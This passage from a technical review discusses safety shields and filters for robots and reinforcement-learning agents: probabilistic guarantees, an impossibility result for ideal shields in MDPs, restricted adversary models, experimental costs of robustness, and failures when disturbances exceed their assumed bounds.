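For 20 steps and ε = 0.1, δ is about 0.005. In the main example, a robot walks along a corridor one metre wide, and noise moves it sideways with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres per step. The filter splits δ equally between the two walls and keeps the robot's planned position at least about 8 centimetres from each. A worst-case filter would do the same if D contained only noise of up to 8 centimetres, so in this example the probability requirement amounts to a choice of D.

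The task controller deliberately steered the robot towards a wall. With allowed exit probabilities of 20, 10 and 1 per cent, the robot left the corridor in 7.7, 3.7 and 0.5 per cent of 5,000 runs. With an older method based on expected values, it left in 0.02 per cent of runs when 10 per cent was allowed, but that method found no permissible action when the limit was 1 per cent. Teuwen and colleagues attribute a factor of about two in their own method's remaining conservatism to the equal split, since the robot is only ever near one wall.

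Probabilities also change what a shield can know. A worst-case shield can judge each action from the current state, but the probability of an accident depends on what the agent would have done in situations that did not occur. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that this makes an ideal shield impossible. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the next state with given probabilities.)

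The counterexample amounts to a coin toss that sends an agent into one of two rooms, each offering a harmless action and a fatal one. The permitted probability of death is one half, so an agent that would take the fatal action in only one room is acceptable, while one that would take it in both is not. When an agent attempts the fatal action in the left room, the shield cannot distinguish between these two cases, so it must either block an acceptable agent or let an unacceptable one through.

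A shield can still be safe if the room in which it allows the fatal action is fixed in advance. Heck and colleagues build such shields from records of earlier runs, and add an observed choice only if the worst policy the enlarged shield would allow stays within the limit. They also prove that changing the shield during a run can be unsafe, so the rule has to be fixed before the chance event, as u has to come before d. In the example, a shield chosen after the coin toss would allow the fatal action in whichever room came up, and the agent would die every time.

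A common type of shield fails for a related reason. It blocks an action only if the action raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a chosen factor. In one of the paper's examples, every run ends with an unavoidable risk of 10 per cent, and the agent can take an additional risk of 10 per cent at each of two earlier points. Taking one of these risks raises the total to 19 per cent, which is less than double, so a shield with a factor of two allows both. Taking both raises it to 27 per cent, which exceeds a limit of 20 per cent.

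The transition probabilities may also be unknown. The 2025 version of *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives strict guarantees throughout learning, but assumes that the safety-relevant probabilities are known. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate them while the agent explores and compute the shield from the estimate. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a set of possible probabilities, so the quantifier order becomes a policy, then every model in the set, then chance.

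Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that their shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe one, which seems to contradict the impossibility result. Both results can hold only if their shield receives more than the action proposed in the current run. For instance, they would no longer conflict if the agent announced before the coin toss how much risk it would take in each room.

### Restricted models of other agents

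People and vehicles react, so a fixed probability distribution describes them poorly. A worst-case model, however, can make the task impossible. In a simulation by So and colleagues, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 metres per second crosses a crowd of five agents that move at 0.9 metres per second. An agent that was free to chase the robot across open ground would eventually catch it, so no state would be safe for all time.

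So and colleagues therefore let an adversary push an agent towards the robot only briefly, once it comes within the robot's sensing range. A guarantee based on such a restriction covers every behaviour the restriction allows, but only those. The strictest restriction allows a single behaviour. In their experiment with real robots, a four-legged robot had to avoid a small drone. In the training model, the drone flew straight at constant speed, but during the test it turned towards the robot at random. A filter that treated the model as exact let the robot collide with the drone, while the effort-based filter, which treats unexpected turns as a disturbance, avoided a collision.

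### What robustness costs in experiments

Tonkens and colleagues measured the drawbacks of a large D most directly. In their simulation, a drone flies to a series of goals among buildings, in wind that gets stronger closer to the ground. They tested each filter on 50 flights with random wind fields. The table shows the share of flights that broke a safety constraint and the average closest distance to the goals.

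| Wind the filter assumes | Value function | Flights with a violation | Distance to goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| the strongest wind, everywhere | grid | 0% | 1.95 |
| the current wind, constant | grid | 96% | 1.09 |
| the current wind, constant | neural network | 90% | 1.19 |
| the current wind, growing | grid | 2% | 0.78 |
| the current wind, growing | neural network | 34% | 1.02 |

The worst-case filter was safe but often never let the drone leave its starting region. Allowing for growth in the wind mostly fixed this, but one flight in 50 failed. The last two rows use the same assumption about the wind and differ mainly in numerical error. This error made the filter less safe, and many of its violations occurred outside the windy areas.

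In one simulation by So and colleagues, worst-case filters with larger assumed bounds were safer but intervened more. The effort-based filter was as safe as the safest of them and intervened less. The disturbances in that test were short, high peaks, which suit an effort budget. In their crowd simulation, filters with small bounds had too many collisions and filters with large bounds made too little progress. The effort-based filter combined safety and progress better and did not require tuning a bound.

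Robustness does not always reduce performance. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a task in which an agent balances a pole on a cart. Without a filter, the agent violated the safety limits in 23 per cent of steps and earned a reward of 88.5. With a robust filter, it had no violations and earned 88.6. Each method had only three training runs, but the result is plausible because balancing a pole gives the agent no reason to go near the limits. A drone that has to fly low between buildings does have a reason to go near its limits. *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (2026) finds that when the design uses one worst-case bound for all cases, performance falls as the disturbance grows.

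None of these experiments isolates the effect of the quantifier order. They change the kind of guarantee, the way of computing the value function, or D, but not what the controller knows about the disturbance when it acts. They also don't compare worst-case, probabilistic and disturbance-free filters on the same task. It therefore remains unknown how much of the measured caution comes from the order.

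### When the disturbance exceeds the bound

A smaller D gives the agent more freedom, but the guarantee covers only disturbances in D. Suppose the line example uses three stages and a bound of 0.25, and the wind actually blows at 0.5 away from the target. The state x₀ = 1.4 is recoverable even in this wind, but the shield allows the drone to fly towards the target as slowly as a quarter of full speed during the first stage. If it does, the wind carries it out to 1.57. With two stages left, only states up to 1.07 are recoverable, and if the wind keeps blowing, the drone ends at 0.9 even at full speed. The shield fails to protect some states that a larger bound would have protected, because it allows actions that are safe only in weaker wind.

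Worst-case filters fail in the same way when their bound is too small. In the simulation with high peaks, the disturbance exceeded their bounds, and the system collided. A probabilistic guarantee can also fail when its assumption about the disturbance is wrong. The guarantee of Teuwen and colleagues assumes that every disturbance comes independently from one distribution, so samples from calm days do not justify it in a storm.

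Fisac and colleagues flew a quadrotor along a slow up-and-down path, assuming a disturbance bound of ±2 metres per second squared. After 45 seconds they switched on a fan near the ground, whose effect grew as the vehicle descended. Without further checks, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. In a second flight, the system compared the measured disturbance with its model and handed over to the safe controller when the two no longer agreed. The system then kept the quadrotor out of the disturbed region for the rest of the flight.

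Such a check helps only if the mismatch shows up early enough. In the line example, the drone can detect the stronger wind at the end of the first stage, when it is already at 1.57 and is no longer guaranteed to reach the target.
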